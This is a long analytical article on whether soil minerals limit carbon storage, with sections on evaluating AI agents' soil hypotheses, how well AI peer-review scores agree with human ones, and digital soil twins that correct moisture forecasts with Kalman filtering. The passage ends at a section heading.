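Johan Six, who had helped to develop the saturation hypothesis two decades earlier, reanalysed the German data with colleagues. They argue that researchers should plot mineral-associated carbon against the soil's silt and clay content and find the limit from the upper edge of the points. From earlier studies and their own reanalysis, they put the limit at about 82 grams of carbon per kilogram of silt and clay in soils dominated by 2:1 clays, whose layers consist of two silica sheets around one of alumina. They put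 it at about 46 grams for 1:1 clays such as kaolinite, which are common in heavily weathered tropical soils.

They had two main complaints about the German study. First, the laboratory had used 15 kilojoules of ultrasound on each 10-gram sample, when an earlier study had recommended 3 and found that 5 or more broke up plant fragments. Second, many of the richest soils were wet. Microbes decompose carbon slowly without oxygen, so carbon can build up in wet soils whether or not minerals protect it.

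Of the 189 soils, 159 were below the limit of 84 that Six and colleagues took from the earlier studies. Of the 30 above it, 17 belonged to waterlogged soil types, and the team had reasons to exclude another five. Seven of the remaining eight were only slightly over the limit. Without the waterlogged and human-made soils, the upper edge of the data was 78, close to the earlier estimates of 81 to 86.

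The reanalysis shows that high loadings are rare in well-drained German farmland, but it is weaker evidence that any of these soils are saturated. Six and colleagues drew their line using the 90th percentile, which exists for any set of soils, saturated or not. They also required the line to be straight and to pass through the origin, because a clay particle's capacity shouldn't depend on how many other particles surround it. But Begill and colleagues had found that loading varies with the amount of fine particles, so a straight line excludes by assumption part of what they reported. The exclusions also have a large effect. *Mineral Stabilization Slows Losses of Peatland Carbon Following Long‐Term Drainage for Agriculture* (2026) gives a maximum of 166 grams per kilogram of silt and clay in drained peatland, twice the usual figure, but the rules of Six and colleagues would exclude such soils.

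The German team had already answered similar criticism from Francesca Cotrufo and colleagues. In *Response to: "The robust concept of mineral-associated organic matter saturation"*, Poeplau, Begill and Don (2023) excluded the groundwater-affected soils and those whose fine particles had an unusually high ratio of carbon to nitrogen, a sign of plant fragments, and the straight line hardly changed. They also argued that Cotrufo's method, 18 hours of shaking with beads, was at least as harsh as their ultrasound. This answers the criticism as it applies to the graph against total carbon. Six and colleagues were using a different graph, so each side can be right about its own graph.

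The reply also criticised an earlier estimate by Cotrufo's group, which had put the ceiling at about 45 grams per kilogram of whole soil. The group had measured mineral-associated carbon in 186 samples and used machine learning to predict it for 9,415. None of the measured samples held more than 47 grams, so the model had no examples of higher values to learn from. A random forest, for instance, cannot predict more than the highest value it was fitted to, and on a graph the resulting plateau looks the same as soil saturation.

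### Mineral capacity and effective capacity

Georgiou and colleagues reviewed the arguments for and against saturation in *Soil Carbon Saturation*, published in May 2025. They use the terms mineral capacity and effective capacity, and separating the two makes the dispute easier to follow. Mineral capacity is how much carbon the soil's particles could hold with unlimited plant material. Effective capacity is how much a soil can hold in practice, given its climate and plants. A dry Spanish field may never come near the carbon content of a cool, wet Irish one with the same clay.

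In *Revisiting the soil carbon saturation concept to inform a risk index* (2025), Breure, De Rosa and colleagues tried to estimate effective capacity across the European Union and the United Kingdom. They divided the soils into 16 zones by dryness, plant growth, acidity and landform, and drew an upper boundary for each. A straight boundary gave an average of 45 grams per kilogram of fine particles, about half the usual mineral limit. But it fitted badly in most zones, where it was too low for sandy soils and too high for fine ones. Two other kinds of boundary, which allowed for this pattern, gave averages of 34 and 28.5 grams. Cotrufo is a co-author, so a group that accepts saturation has now found the same pattern as its German critics.

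These figures may be too low. Breure and colleagues predicted the carbon fractions of 6,548 samples from their spectra. The model they used was fitted to soils with at most 50 grams of mineral-associated carbon per kilogram, so their estimates may share the problem that the German team found in the 2019 estimate. They say they may have underestimated the capacity of fine-textured soils in some zones.

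Units have also caused problems. In January 2026, Breure, De Rosa and colleagues changed the units of their estimates from grams per kilogram of soil to grams per kilogram of fine particles (*Author Correction*, 2026). Six and colleagues had earlier criticised Georgiou's 2022 paper for comparing a figure in one unit with a figure in the other. For a soil with 40% fine particles, confusing the two units changes the answer by a factor of two and a half. An agent that collects capacity estimates from the literature could easily make the same mistake.

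### Experiments that add carbon

Surveys compare soils that differ in many ways at once. A more direct test is to add carbon and see where it goes.

*No saturation of soil carbon under long-term extreme manure additions* (2025) reports on field experiments that used far more manure than farmers would or should use. Carbon rose by an average of 146% in the sand-sized fraction but only 17% in the fine fraction. The paper concludes that storage is limited by the availability of plant and animal material, because carbon in the fine fraction did not distinctly level off and soils already rich in carbon kept at least as large a share of the added carbon as poorer soils did. However, a supporter of saturation would also expect most of the extra carbon to end up outside the fine fraction, so the averages alone don't show which interpretation is right.

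The barley experiment by Begill and colleagues could follow the new carbon more closely, because the litter contained extra carbon-13, a rare stable form of the element. The soils' loadings ranged from 17 to 135 grams per kilogram of fine particles. Less of the litter reached the fine fraction in soils with high loadings, as the saturation hypothesis predicts. But less of the litter had decomposed in those soils, so the team calculated

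efficiency = new fine carbon / (litter carbon added − litter carbon still in coarse pieces)

On average, 11.8% of the decomposed litter became fine carbon in clayey soils, 11.2% in loamy soils and 10.7% in sandy soils. This efficiency did not fall significantly as loading rose, and new fine carbon formed even at a loading of 135, well above the proposed limit.

New carbon could have replaced old carbon, though, rather than adding to it. Begill and colleagues acknowledge this, and found no net increase in fine carbon in the soils that were already rich in it. They doubt that a lack of space was the reason, because microscope images showed that organic matter covered less than a quarter of the particle surface in five of the six soils examined. The experiment also took place in jars, with finely ground litter and no living roots, which may be why texture made so little difference.

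King and Sokol (2025), in *Soil carbon formation is promoted by saturation deficit and existing mineral-associated carbon*, found support for both sides. They added dissolved, labelled carbon 25 times over six months to soil from 118 plots at 15 US farm sites. More new mineral-associated carbon formed in soils that already had more of it, which fits the idea that new carbon builds up on existing carbon. More also formed in soils with a larger saturation deficit, which fits the idea of a limit.

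These two results are less independent than they seem. The deficit is capacity minus existing carbon, and researchers calculate capacity from silt and clay. A soil with a lot of silt and clay can therefore have both more carbon and a larger deficit than a sandy soil, and may retain more new carbon for a reason other than its deficit. But King and Sokol tested silt and clay content in place of the deficit, and it explained the results less well. They also tracked mainly the new carbon, and think some of the old carbon probably breaks down faster as the stock grows.

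### What would settle the dispute

The most direct experiment would be to add four or five different amounts of plant material to plots of the same soil every year until the carbon stock in each plot levelled off. If inputs alone determine the stock, fine carbon should keep rising roughly in proportion to them. If minerals limit how much fine carbon the soil can hold, each further increase in inputs should add less of it. Few experiments approximate this design, because carbon on minerals turns over so slowly that the stocks might take most of a century to level off.

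Researchers could distinguish a mineral limit from crowding among microbes by repeating the experiment with extra clay or iron oxide mixed into some plots. The added mineral surface should raise a mineral limit. If crowding is the cause, the curve should flatten at about the same point as before, as long as the minerals don't change how the microbes live.

Well-drained clay soils would offer another test. Begill and colleagues base their case on the high loadings of sandy soils, which critics say may be explained by plant fragments or waterlogging. If a clay soil reached a loading of 130 after decades of heavy manuring, and a gentle separation method confirmed it, the limit of 82 would be wrong. If its loading stopped near 82 while the loose fragments kept accumulating, Begill and colleagues would find the result hard to explain.

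Researchers also need to know how long the piled-up carbon lasts. They could label it, stop adding plant material and compare its losses with those of carbon attached directly to a mineral. If the outer layers decay within a few years, there may be a limit on how much carbon a soil's fine particles can protect, even if there is none on how much they can carry.

These tests also give a standard for judging the agents' five hypotheses. All sides accept that minerals, microbes and plant inputs matter, so a hypothesis that only combines them adds little. A useful hypothesis would predict, for an experiment of this kind, a result that a rival explanation rules out.

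### What the answer changes for farmland

Estimates of how much carbon farmland can store depend heavily on the limit chosen. The table applies several limits to the soil from the worked example, which has 40% fine particles holding 12 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil. The comparison is rough because researchers use different size cutoffs for "fine", between 20 and 63 micrometres.

| Estimate | Limit (g C per kg soil) | Room in the top 30 cm (t C per hectare) |
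|---|---|---|
| Hassink, 1997 | 18.9 | 27 |
| Six and colleagues, 2:1 clays | 32.8 | 81 |
| Six and colleagues, 1:1 clays | 18.4 | 25 |
| Breure and colleagues, straight boundary | 18.0 | 24 |
| Breure and colleagues, boundary that sets sandy soils apart | 13.6 | 6 |

The same field could have room for 6 tonnes of carbon or 81, and this uncertainty carries over into national estimates. An analysis of soil tests from about 95% of Finland's farmed land, summarised in the Growing Health Evidence Index, concluded that most mineral soils there already hold more carbon than their minerals can protect. Filling the remaining room in the top 15 centimetres would offset less than 2% of the country's annual greenhouse gas emissions. Globally, Moinet, Hijbeek and colleagues calculate in *Carbon for soils, not soils for carbon* (2023) that allowing for saturation cuts soil carbon's potential contribution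 to limiting climate change by 53% to 81% towards 2100.

Even without a mineral limit, farmland could not store unlimited carbon, because stored carbon decays and has to be replaced. Suppose the farmer wants to add and keep Hassink's 27 tonnes. If mineral-associated carbon lasts a century on average, 0.27 tonnes must form each year just to replace what decays. At the 11% efficiency of the barley experiment, that takes about 2.5 tonnes of extra plant carbon per hectare every year, roughly what the straw of a good wheat crop contains. Keeping the 81 tonnes of room full would take more than 7 tonnes a year, which is comparable to everything a productive European field grows.

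*Towards an ecosystem capacity to stabilise organic carbon in soils* (Poeplau, Dechow and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result with a proper model of carbon turnover. In 74% of the soils studied, local plant growth could not supply enough carbon to reach a loading of 80 grams per kilogram of silt and clay, even if all of it were returned to the soil. The shortfall was most common in fine-textured soils, which have the most room for additional carbon. *Net primary production rather than saturation of mineral surfaces limits soil carbon sequestration* (Poeplau, Dechow and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract on the same work, calls the saturation point irrelevant to plans for storing carbon in soil.

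That probably goes too far, because a limit can slow a soil's carbon gains long before the soil reaches it. In 2022, Georgiou and colleagues used 103 measurements of soils gaining carbon under changed management and found that soils at a tenth of their mineral capacity gained it about three times as fast as soils at half. If the limit causes this difference, governments should pay first for work on depleted clay soils, as Six and colleagues recommend. But depleted soils also lose less carbon each year, so they would gain it faster even if only the balance of inputs and losses mattered. If that balance explains the difference, it matters more where farmers can grow or obtain extra plant material, and whether they can keep supplying it.

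## The five hypotheses and what their evaluation shows

The agents in the Sydney trial had different "research roles", according to 科学网, and drew their five hypotheses about soil carbon from papers the researchers gave them. Experts and AI referees then assessed the hypotheses.

The public accounts leave out most of the trial's design. They don't identify the language model or the experts, say when the model ran, or give the number of agents or runs, the reading list, the instructions or the scores. These details affect how much the result means. The paper came out in May 2026, so the model is at least seven months old, and a current one might do better. Because language models give different answers each time they run, five hypotheses from a single run would be more impressive than the best five from fifty.

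The reading list matters most. If it included *Soil Carbon Saturation*, the 2025 review by Georgiou and colleagues, the agents started with a summary of the whole dispute. The review's 15 authors include Six, Cotrufo and Poeplau, who had argued against one another in print. An agent could draw up a respectable list of hypotheses by carefully reading that one article.

*Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing* sorts systems by where their hypotheses come from: the model's own training, several agents working together, the literature, or data. The Sydney trial combined agents with literature. AstroAgents, a system the review describes, starts from data. One of its agents looks for patterns, and a planner then gives different parts of the data to "scientist" agents to explain. Agents that only read papers can make new connections between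 reported findings, but they can't notice anything unreported.

### The hypotheses one by one

The accounts identify the five hypotheses only by topic: climate influence, saturation thresholds, biological and chemical controls, interdisciplinary feedback, and management strategies. A topic can't be wrong, and almost any experiment would be compatible with the statement that climate influences soil carbon. The agents may well have proposed something more precise under each heading, but judging the topics means asking what had already been published and what sort of claim an experiment could refute. The testable claims in the next few paragraphs are invented examples, not the agents' own.

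Earlier work had already considered climate. Breure and colleagues had estimated separate limits for dry and wet zones, and *The missing number*, posted eight days before the Sydney paper, asks how much more carbon a soil can hold "in the environment in which it occurs". A sharper hypothesis would be that warming lowers the mineral limit as well as speeding up decay. In the model with a mineral limit, the carbon stock levels off at F/(k + F/M), where F is the yearly carbon gain when the minerals are empty, k the decay rate and M the limit. Suppose a cool soil has k = 0.01 and M = 100 tonnes per hectare. Warming might double k or cut M to 60.

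| | Final stock with F = 0.5 (t C per hectare) | Final stock with F = 5 (t C per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Cool soil | 33 | 83 |
| Warm soil, faster decay | 20 | 71 |
| Warm soil, lower mineral limit | 27 | 54 |

Extra plant material narrows the gap between the cool and warm soils from 40% to 14% if warming only speeds up decay, but widens it from 18% to 36% if warming only lowers the limit. Researchers could therefore move blocks of one soil to a cool and a warm site, add different amounts of plant material to each, and measure whether the gap narrows or widens. This experiment could falsify the hypothesis, although the stocks would take decades to settle.

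The topic of saturation thresholds is so close to the researchers' question that an agent could reach it by restating the question. Strictly, a threshold is a point at which the soil starts to behave differently. The model above has no such point, because the gains shrink steadily from the first gram. A real threshold hypothesis would predict that a soil keeps a constant share of new carbon up to some loading and much less beyond it. The barley experiment by Begill and colleagues already counts against a threshold at 82 grams per kilogram of fine particles, since the soils converted litter into fine carbon about as efficiently at loadings well above that as at lower ones. Anyone proposing a threshold now would have to explain that result or put the threshold higher.

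Scientists had also combined biological and chemical controls before the trial. *DGCNN approach links metagenome-derived taxon and functional information*, published in 2024, proposes that carbon content is better explained by climate, soil properties and soil organisms together, and it represents the organisms with DNA from soil samples. The newer process models also represent microbes and minerals together. They include the way soil crumbs protect carbon, as *Soil carbon models, process realism, and AI* explains. An agent would contribute by working out which control matters where. It might propose that microbes limit storage in carbon-poor clay soils, while minerals limit it in carbon-rich sandy soils. Extra clay should then raise storage in the sandy soils and do almost nothing in the clay soils. The hypothesis would be wrong if extra clay raised storage equally in both.

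The accounts differ on the fourth topic. FoodIngredientsFirst calls it "interdisciplinary feedback", while 科学网 has a phrase that means feedback between systems. Feedback between disciplines would be a proposal about how scientists work. Feedback between systems is a claim about nature, and a familiar one: soil with more carbon tends to have a better structure, plants grow better in it, and they return more carbon. With no mineral limit, the simplest version is

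dC/dt = F₀ + gC − kC

where g is the strength of the feedback. The stock levels off at F₀/(k − g). With F₀ = 0.5 and k = 0.01, it reaches 50 tonnes without feedback. If each tonne of soil carbon leads plants to supply enough for another 2 kilograms of mineral-associated carbon a year (g = 0.002), the stock reaches 62.5 tonnes. To test this, researchers could raise the carbon in some plots with compost, give the other plots the same nutrients as fertiliser, and measure how much carbon the plants return to each. If there is no difference, the feedback is too weak to matter there.

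Management strategies had also been published already. Six and colleagues, for example, had recommended starting with depleted clay soils. Three weeks after the Sydney paper, Von Cossel (2026) made a more specific claim. *Dual Saturation in Soil Carbon Sequestration* argues that the limits of the soil are only part of the constraint, because farmers also have a limited capacity to carry out complicated ecological methods. This could be tested without any soil chemistry. A government could offer some randomly chosen farms extra labour and machinery for cover crops, offer others the same value in cash, and compare the area each group plants. If the farms given labour and machinery plant no more than the others, a shortage of either is probably not what limits planting.

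None of the five topics was new, though some of the specific claims may have been. Some evidence suggests that AI is worse at specifics than at choosing topics. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares AI-generated ideas with human-written papers, using a checklist for each paper. The AI ideas fully matched 24% of the items about the research problem, but only 5% of the items in each of the other categories. This suggests that a good system should at least be able to propose five sensible topics, and that the mechanisms and measurements it proposes are a better guide to its ability, although an idea that departs from a human paper isn't necessarily worse.

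### "Beyond" current tools and in line with experts

FoodIngredientsFirst reports that the agents' outputs went "beyond" what is currently in use and also aligned with expert research. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true if the first compares the agents with current AI tools. A random forest that maps soil carbon produces numbers, while the agents produced explanations in words, which would go beyond a map even if they all came from a textbook.

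But any chatbot can also produce explanations in words. A more useful comparison would be with a single language model given the same papers and asked for five hypotheses. FoodIngredientsFirst and 科学网 mention no such comparison, nor any blind scoring or field test. Without such a comparison, there is no way to tell whether the team of agents added anything to the model it ran on.

Agreement with experts is weak evidence of discovery because the agents had read papers that experts wrote. Suppose experts would approve 90% of the hypotheses from a system that only rephrases its reading, but might approve 80% from a system that reasons its way to new ideas, since some new ideas look wrong at first. Approval would then be slight evidence that a system was only rephrasing. Agreement does show that the agents avoided obvious mistakes, which is useful to know before relying on them for a literature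 review.

Expert disagreement with a hypothesis can also be informative. If a system had proposed in 2022 that German farmland has no detectable upper limit for mineral-associated carbon, many experts would have rated the hypothesis poorly. Begill and colleagues published that finding in 2023. Soil scientists still disagree about whether it is right, but the paper has led to more new work than a restatement of the accepted view would have.

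科学网 also reports that the agents can speed up the early stages of research, but the public accounts give no times. To support the claim, the researchers would need to time people working with and without agents, and include the time spent checking the agents' work. In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik warn that people may spend more effort finding and fixing an agent's errors than they would have spent using existing methods.

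### How AI ideas fare once people carry them out

The best evidence on expert judgement comes from computer science, where an experiment may take weeks instead of decades. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues compared research ideas about prompting language models, some from people and some from a language model. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), the study had three groups of 49 proposals: human ideas, AI ideas that the system selected, and AI ideas that a person selected. A program rewrote all the proposals in a similar style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell which were which. In all, 104 researchers took part.

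The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones and found no significant difference in feasibility. The comparison wasn't quite even, because each person contributed one idea, while the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ideas to 43 expert researchers, who ran the experiments and wrote up the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) collects the results, which come from 181 reviews by 58 reviewers. The table shows how the average scores, on a 10-point scale, changed between the idea and the finished project.

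| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.00 and the human ideas at 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, although this difference was not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. Reviewers who see only an idea have to guess whether it will work, and they overestimated the AI ideas.

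Selection may explain part of this. The AI ideas had come top in a tournament among thousands, which ranked them by how good they looked. A weak idea can look good if its proposal is persuasive, and the more ideas there are, the more likely it is that some weak ones will rank highly this way. Soil agents that rank their hypotheses by debate would run the same risk.

The language models in these studies are old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. But the studies also exposed a weakness in the reviewers that better models won't remove. An expert who overrates a hypothesis about prompting may find out within a month or two, but a soil scientist who does the same might have to wait ten years.

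Minasny and McBratney want agents to work with scientists, so a study of people working with AI is closer to what they propose. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares proposals that people developed with AI to ones developed with another person. The AI-assisted proposals scored higher on correctness and soundness. But the two kinds addressed the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so some of the difference in scores may come from the choice of question.

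### How well AI referees agree with human ones

In simulated peer review, a program gives each referee agent the hypothesis and instructions, such as to look for missing evidence or judge originality. The agent writes comments and often gives a score. Another agent may act as editor, combining the reviews and asking for revisions. The process takes minutes and costs little, so it is useful for finding weaknesses before asking an expert. A favourable review supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the referee agents' judgement is reliable.

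Most studies of that judgement use machine-learning papers, because some of the field's big conferences publish their reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares scores for 60 papers submitted to one of them, ICLR 2026. A correlation of 1 means that two reviewers' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation |
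|---|---|
| Two people | 0.14 |
| A person and an AI model | 0.15 |
| Two AI models (GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.49 |

The sample is small, and the human reviewers gave their scores before discussing the papers. Across the whole conference, the correlation between two people's scores was 0.18. Taken at face value, the table shows that a single AI referee agrees with a person about as well as another person does, which is a fair result.

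Panels are another matter. Suppose that each member of a panel correlates at c with an outside human reviewer, and at a with the other members. The average score of n members then correlates with the outsider's score at

r = c√n / √(1 + (n − 1)a)

With the figures from the table, a panel of 20 people reaches 0.33 and a panel of 20 AI referees reaches 0.21. A larger human panel would do better, up to 0.37, but a larger AI panel would barely improve on 0.21 because the AI referees agree too much with one another.

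Agreement with human reviewers also varies a great deal between models. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores for 50 ICLR papers correlated at 0.62 with the average human score, and another's at −0.01. Averaging several reviewers' scores gives a more stable measure than one reviewer's score, which helps to explain the 0.62. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) finds that agreement also depends on which papers are reviewed. One review system correlated at 0.36 with human reviewers on papers from NeurIPS 2024, but at only 0.17 on papers from ICML 2025. A different system did better on the ICML papers, at 0.44. For a simulated review of soil hypotheses, agreement could fall anywhere in this range, and it will remain unknown until soil scientists score the same hypotheses.

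AI referees seem to have particular trouble telling good work from excellent work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR submissions. The human reviewers rated papers chosen for talks above those accepted as posters, and none of the models reproduced that difference. The models also gave a narrower range of scores. If the five soil hypotheses were all reasonable, as the experts apparently thought, simulated review might have been unable to identify the best.

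Research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also shows that AI reviews concentrate on technical soundness and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. Novelty matters a lot in the Sydney trial because the agents' topics are sound but familiar.

The closest counterpart to the trial is *EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026), from Earth observation. It began with 1,475 NASA datasets and a record of which ones scientists had used together. A neural network trained on that record suggested new pairs to combine. Three agents then filtered the pairs, wrote hypotheses about them and evaluated the results, which gave 160 hypotheses on subjects from glaciers to plant growth.

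For comparison, Ghazanfari and colleagues also held back some pairs that scientists had used together and had the system rate hypotheses about them. The new pairs scored nearly as well as the held-back ones. The team then ran the pipeline with different combinations of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking of the hypotheses stayed stable, but the absolute scores depended strongly on which model was the judge. A high score from a simulated review therefore means little by itself, although the ranking may be useful. Even a stable ranking could be wrong if both models prefer the same kind of hypothesis.

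### Hypotheses that held up in the laboratory

An experiment gives the strongest evidence, because its outcome doesn't depend on how persuasive the proposal was. Most of the successes so far come from biology and chemistry. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes laboratory tests of the Google system's hypotheses in three areas of biomedicine, one of which produced the leukaemia results. The Google team also removed agents one at a time to measure what each contributed. The Sydney team could easily do the same.

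Another area was liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Yuan Guan, Gary Peltz and colleagues at Stanford University reported in 2025 that the system had suggested three types of drug, two of which reduced signs of scarring in human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Peltz picked two drugs himself, and neither worked. The soil trial lacks this kind of comparison, but this one is very small. If the system and Peltz had chosen equally well, there would still have been a 30% chance that both successes were among the system's picks.

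Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses experimental results as well as papers. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* cites it as an example of a "lab-in-the-loop" system, which connects literature search to planning and validation. Robin looked for treatments for a common cause of blindness. People carried out the experiments it proposed and gave it the data, and in a later round it suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that helped eye cells in a dish clear debris. Such a loop addresses the problem that Si and colleagues found, because it soon eliminates ideas that look good but fail in the laboratory.

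These cases show that agents can produce hypotheses that survive a test, but not how often, because teams tend to publish successes. A success is also weaker evidence if the system made hundreds of suggestions. Soil science has no comparable case yet. *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences* notes that agents have already helped to discover new materials and nanobodies (small antibody fragments), while Earth science is only beginning to follow. One reason is surely that cells in a dish respond within days.

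A quicker method is to test whether agents can rediscover known hypotheses. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* describes MOOSE-Chem, a family of systems that does this with the chemical literature. Soil scientists could give agents only papers from before 2023 and see whether the agents propose that carbon piles up on existing carbon. But the language model was probably trained on the later papers. Rediscovery also shows only that a system can reach a known answer to a question that a person has already judged worth asking.

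### A fair test for soil hypotheses

New data would avoid that problem, since no model can have had access to results that don't exist yet. Soil scientists could build a test around an experiment like the barley one, which took two years. They would choose perhaps 60 soils that differ in clay, carbon and minerals, and announce that they will add labelled litter to all of them. Before the experiment starts, contestants would submit hypotheses about how much of the litter's carbon ends up on fine particles in each soil.

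There should be four groups:

- soil scientists working alone
- a single language model
- a team of agents
- soil scientists working with the team of agents

All contestants would receive the same papers and soil description, and the single model would have the same computing budget as the team. Each contestant could consider any number of ideas but submit only one, so that the agents wouldn't get thousands of attempts against one human attempt.

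An editor would put every submission into the same form, with a mechanism, a rival explanation and predictions with probabilities. Experts would rate novelty and plausibility without knowing who or what had written each one. Their ratings would show whether experts can recognise a good soil hypothesis in advance, but wouldn't decide the result. The ratings would also be noisy. If soil scientists agreed no better than ICLR reviewers, whose ratings correlate at 0.18, each hypothesis would need about 18 ratings from each of two separate panels for the panels' averages to correlate at 0.8.

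The data would decide the result. For each prediction, the organisers would compare the probability the hypothesis gave to the actual outcome, p, with the probability from a simple existing model, q:

score = log₂(p / q)

Suppose that the existing model gives a 50% chance that clay soils with high loadings will keep less of the new carbon than other clay soils. A hypothesis that puts the chance at 80% gains 0.68 points if this happens and loses 1.32 if it doesn't. A contestant that writes only that minerals, microbes and climate all matter has no reason to depart from 50%, so it scores zero, however well its statement aligns with expert research.

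Five hypotheses would be far too few to compare two groups reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations), the organisers would need about 26 independent submissions from each group. For a medium difference (0.5), they would need 64. They could run the agents repeatedly to get that many, though runs of one system resemble each other and so provide less evidence than submissions from separate systems would. Finding enough soil scientists would be harder, but Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 researchers. The organisers should also repeat the contest on other questions, such as the effect of drought or deeper roots, because a single experiment could favour one group's preferred mechanism by chance.

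Most of the cost would be in the soil experiment, which soil scientists have other reasons to run. Results would take about three years. If the scientists working with agents scored clearly higher than those working alone, this would support the central claim of the Sydney proposal much better than any amount of expert approval. If they scored the same but finished in half the time, the agents would still be useful. If the single model matched the team, soil scientists could use it instead of the multi-agent system.

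## Digital soil twins

Digital soil twins, the continually updated computer models in the Sydney proposal, are much easier to judge than hypotheses about soil carbon. Anyone with a moisture probe can check a twin's moisture forecast the next day, while such a hypothesis may take decades to test.

A digital soil twin runs a simulation model and uses each new reading to correct the model's estimate of present conditions, from which the next forecast starts. Three better-known tools resemble a twin. A soil map gives a paddock's clay content or carbon, but the values stay the same until somebody makes a new map. A one-off simulation can start from the map and calculate the paddock's moisture for a whole summer, but if there is a storm that nobody forecast, its results will be wrong from then on. A sensor dashboard shows the current moisture at the probe but has no model for estimating next week's.

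*Cognitive Soil Digital Twin for Monitoring the Soil Ecosystem* (2023) set out a conceptual framework for a soil digital twin before the Sydney paper. *Speed breeding in upland cotton (Gossypium hirsutum L)*, a review of plant breeding, notes that many agricultural "twins" are digital models or digital shadows. A digital model relies mostly on people to transfer data between field and computer by hand, while a digital shadow uses instruments for more of the transfer. Some definitions also require a full twin to control something in the field, such as an irrigation valve. A less demanding test is whether new measurements keep correcting the model.

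### Forecast, measurement and correction

*Plant Wearable Sensors for Data-Driven Precision Agriculture* describes the twin's work as a repeated cycle of forecast, observation, update and decision. Soil moisture shows how the cycle runs. Soil scientists express moisture as a fraction of the soil's volume, so 0.25 means that a quarter of the soil is water. A simple forecast for one layer is

tomorrow's moisture = today's moisture + (rain + irrigation − evaporation and plant uptake − drainage) / layer thickness

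with the water and the thickness both in millimetres. If the top 300 millimetres are at 0.25 and lose 3 millimetres on a dry day, the forecast is 0.24.

The next day a sensor reads 0.30. The twin should neither ignore the reading nor accept it completely, because both numbers contain errors. Suppose the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the sensor 0.02. The weight on the reading is

w = 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.69

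and the corrected moisture is 0.24 + 0.69 × (0.30 − 0.24), or about 0.28. Its standard deviation is 0.03 × √(1 − 0.69), or about 0.017, which is smaller than that of the forecast or the sensor. The next forecast starts from 0.28. After another dry day it would be 0.27.

This is the simplest case of a Kalman filter. According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), such filters suit twins because they repeatedly combine predictions with incoming measurements. They can also be used to calculate how quickly a twin becomes less certain without new readings. If each day's forecast adds an independent error of 0.01, the standard deviation returns to 0.03 after about six days without a reading.

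A reading at one depth can also correct the estimate at another. An ensemble Kalman filter runs many copies of the model with slightly different rainfall and soil properties. When the copies that are wetter near the surface are usually also wetter at depth, a high surface reading raises the deep estimate. If the deeper layer has a standard deviation of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.5 with the surface, the reading in the earlier example would raise its moisture estimate by 0.014. NASA uses this method to estimate moisture in the top metre of soil from its SMAP satellite, which observes only the top 5 centimetres.

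The arithmetic works only if the stated errors are right. *Multi-Channel Soil Moisture Measurement* (2026) reports a test of how much a probe's accuracy depends on inserting it properly. Researchers inserted one probe 15 times within 4 square metres of sandy field and compared its readings with oven-dried samples. The ordinary signal was off by up to 15%, and an improved signal by only 3%. If an air gap makes a probe read too low every day, repeated corrections will pull the twin towards the wrong value while its calculated uncertainty shrinks. Averages can hide such faults. In *SODS*, a field study, the average moisture was 16.2% from the probes and 15.4% from the laboratory, but individual probes could still have had large errors that cancelled out.

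### What agents would add

The forecast is a water budget and the correction is a weighted average, so neither needs a language model. Ordinary code can do both in a fraction of a second and give the same result every time.

But much of the work of building the twins, which the abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation site gives to agents, lies outside this loop. Somebody has to notice that a probe has drifted, find an old soil survey, or decide whether a satellite product is good enough for a small paddock. Somebody also has to choose a model and set its parameters. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system by Yuchen Xia and colleagues in which agents do this for industrial processes. The agents observe the simulation, reason about it, choose new settings and summarise the result, and they keep adjusting until the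 simulation meets the user's goal.

Agents could also explain the results. In *DigitalPedon*, Youssef and Badreldin present an open-source twin of a soil profile built on sensor data and conventional models. Users can ask about the soil in plain words through a language model. The four experiments tested whether the software sets up a profile correctly, runs its models consistently, follows a data standard and accepts new models, but not how accurate its forecasts are.

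*Mimir* (2026) describes an irrigation system in which a fixed soil-water model calculates the state of the soil and the range of feasible actions, and a language model reasons only within those limits. Its performance stayed in the same broad range across language models of different sizes, so a farm might manage with a small, cheap one. Keeping the soil calculation separate also protects the correction step. If an agent guessed the moisture from a written report, nobody would know the standard deviation of its guess or how much weight to give it. But *Mimir* acknowledges that existing controllers work well where people have specified the model and the goal, which leaves agents the less well-defined cases.

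### The daily moisture map of Tasmania

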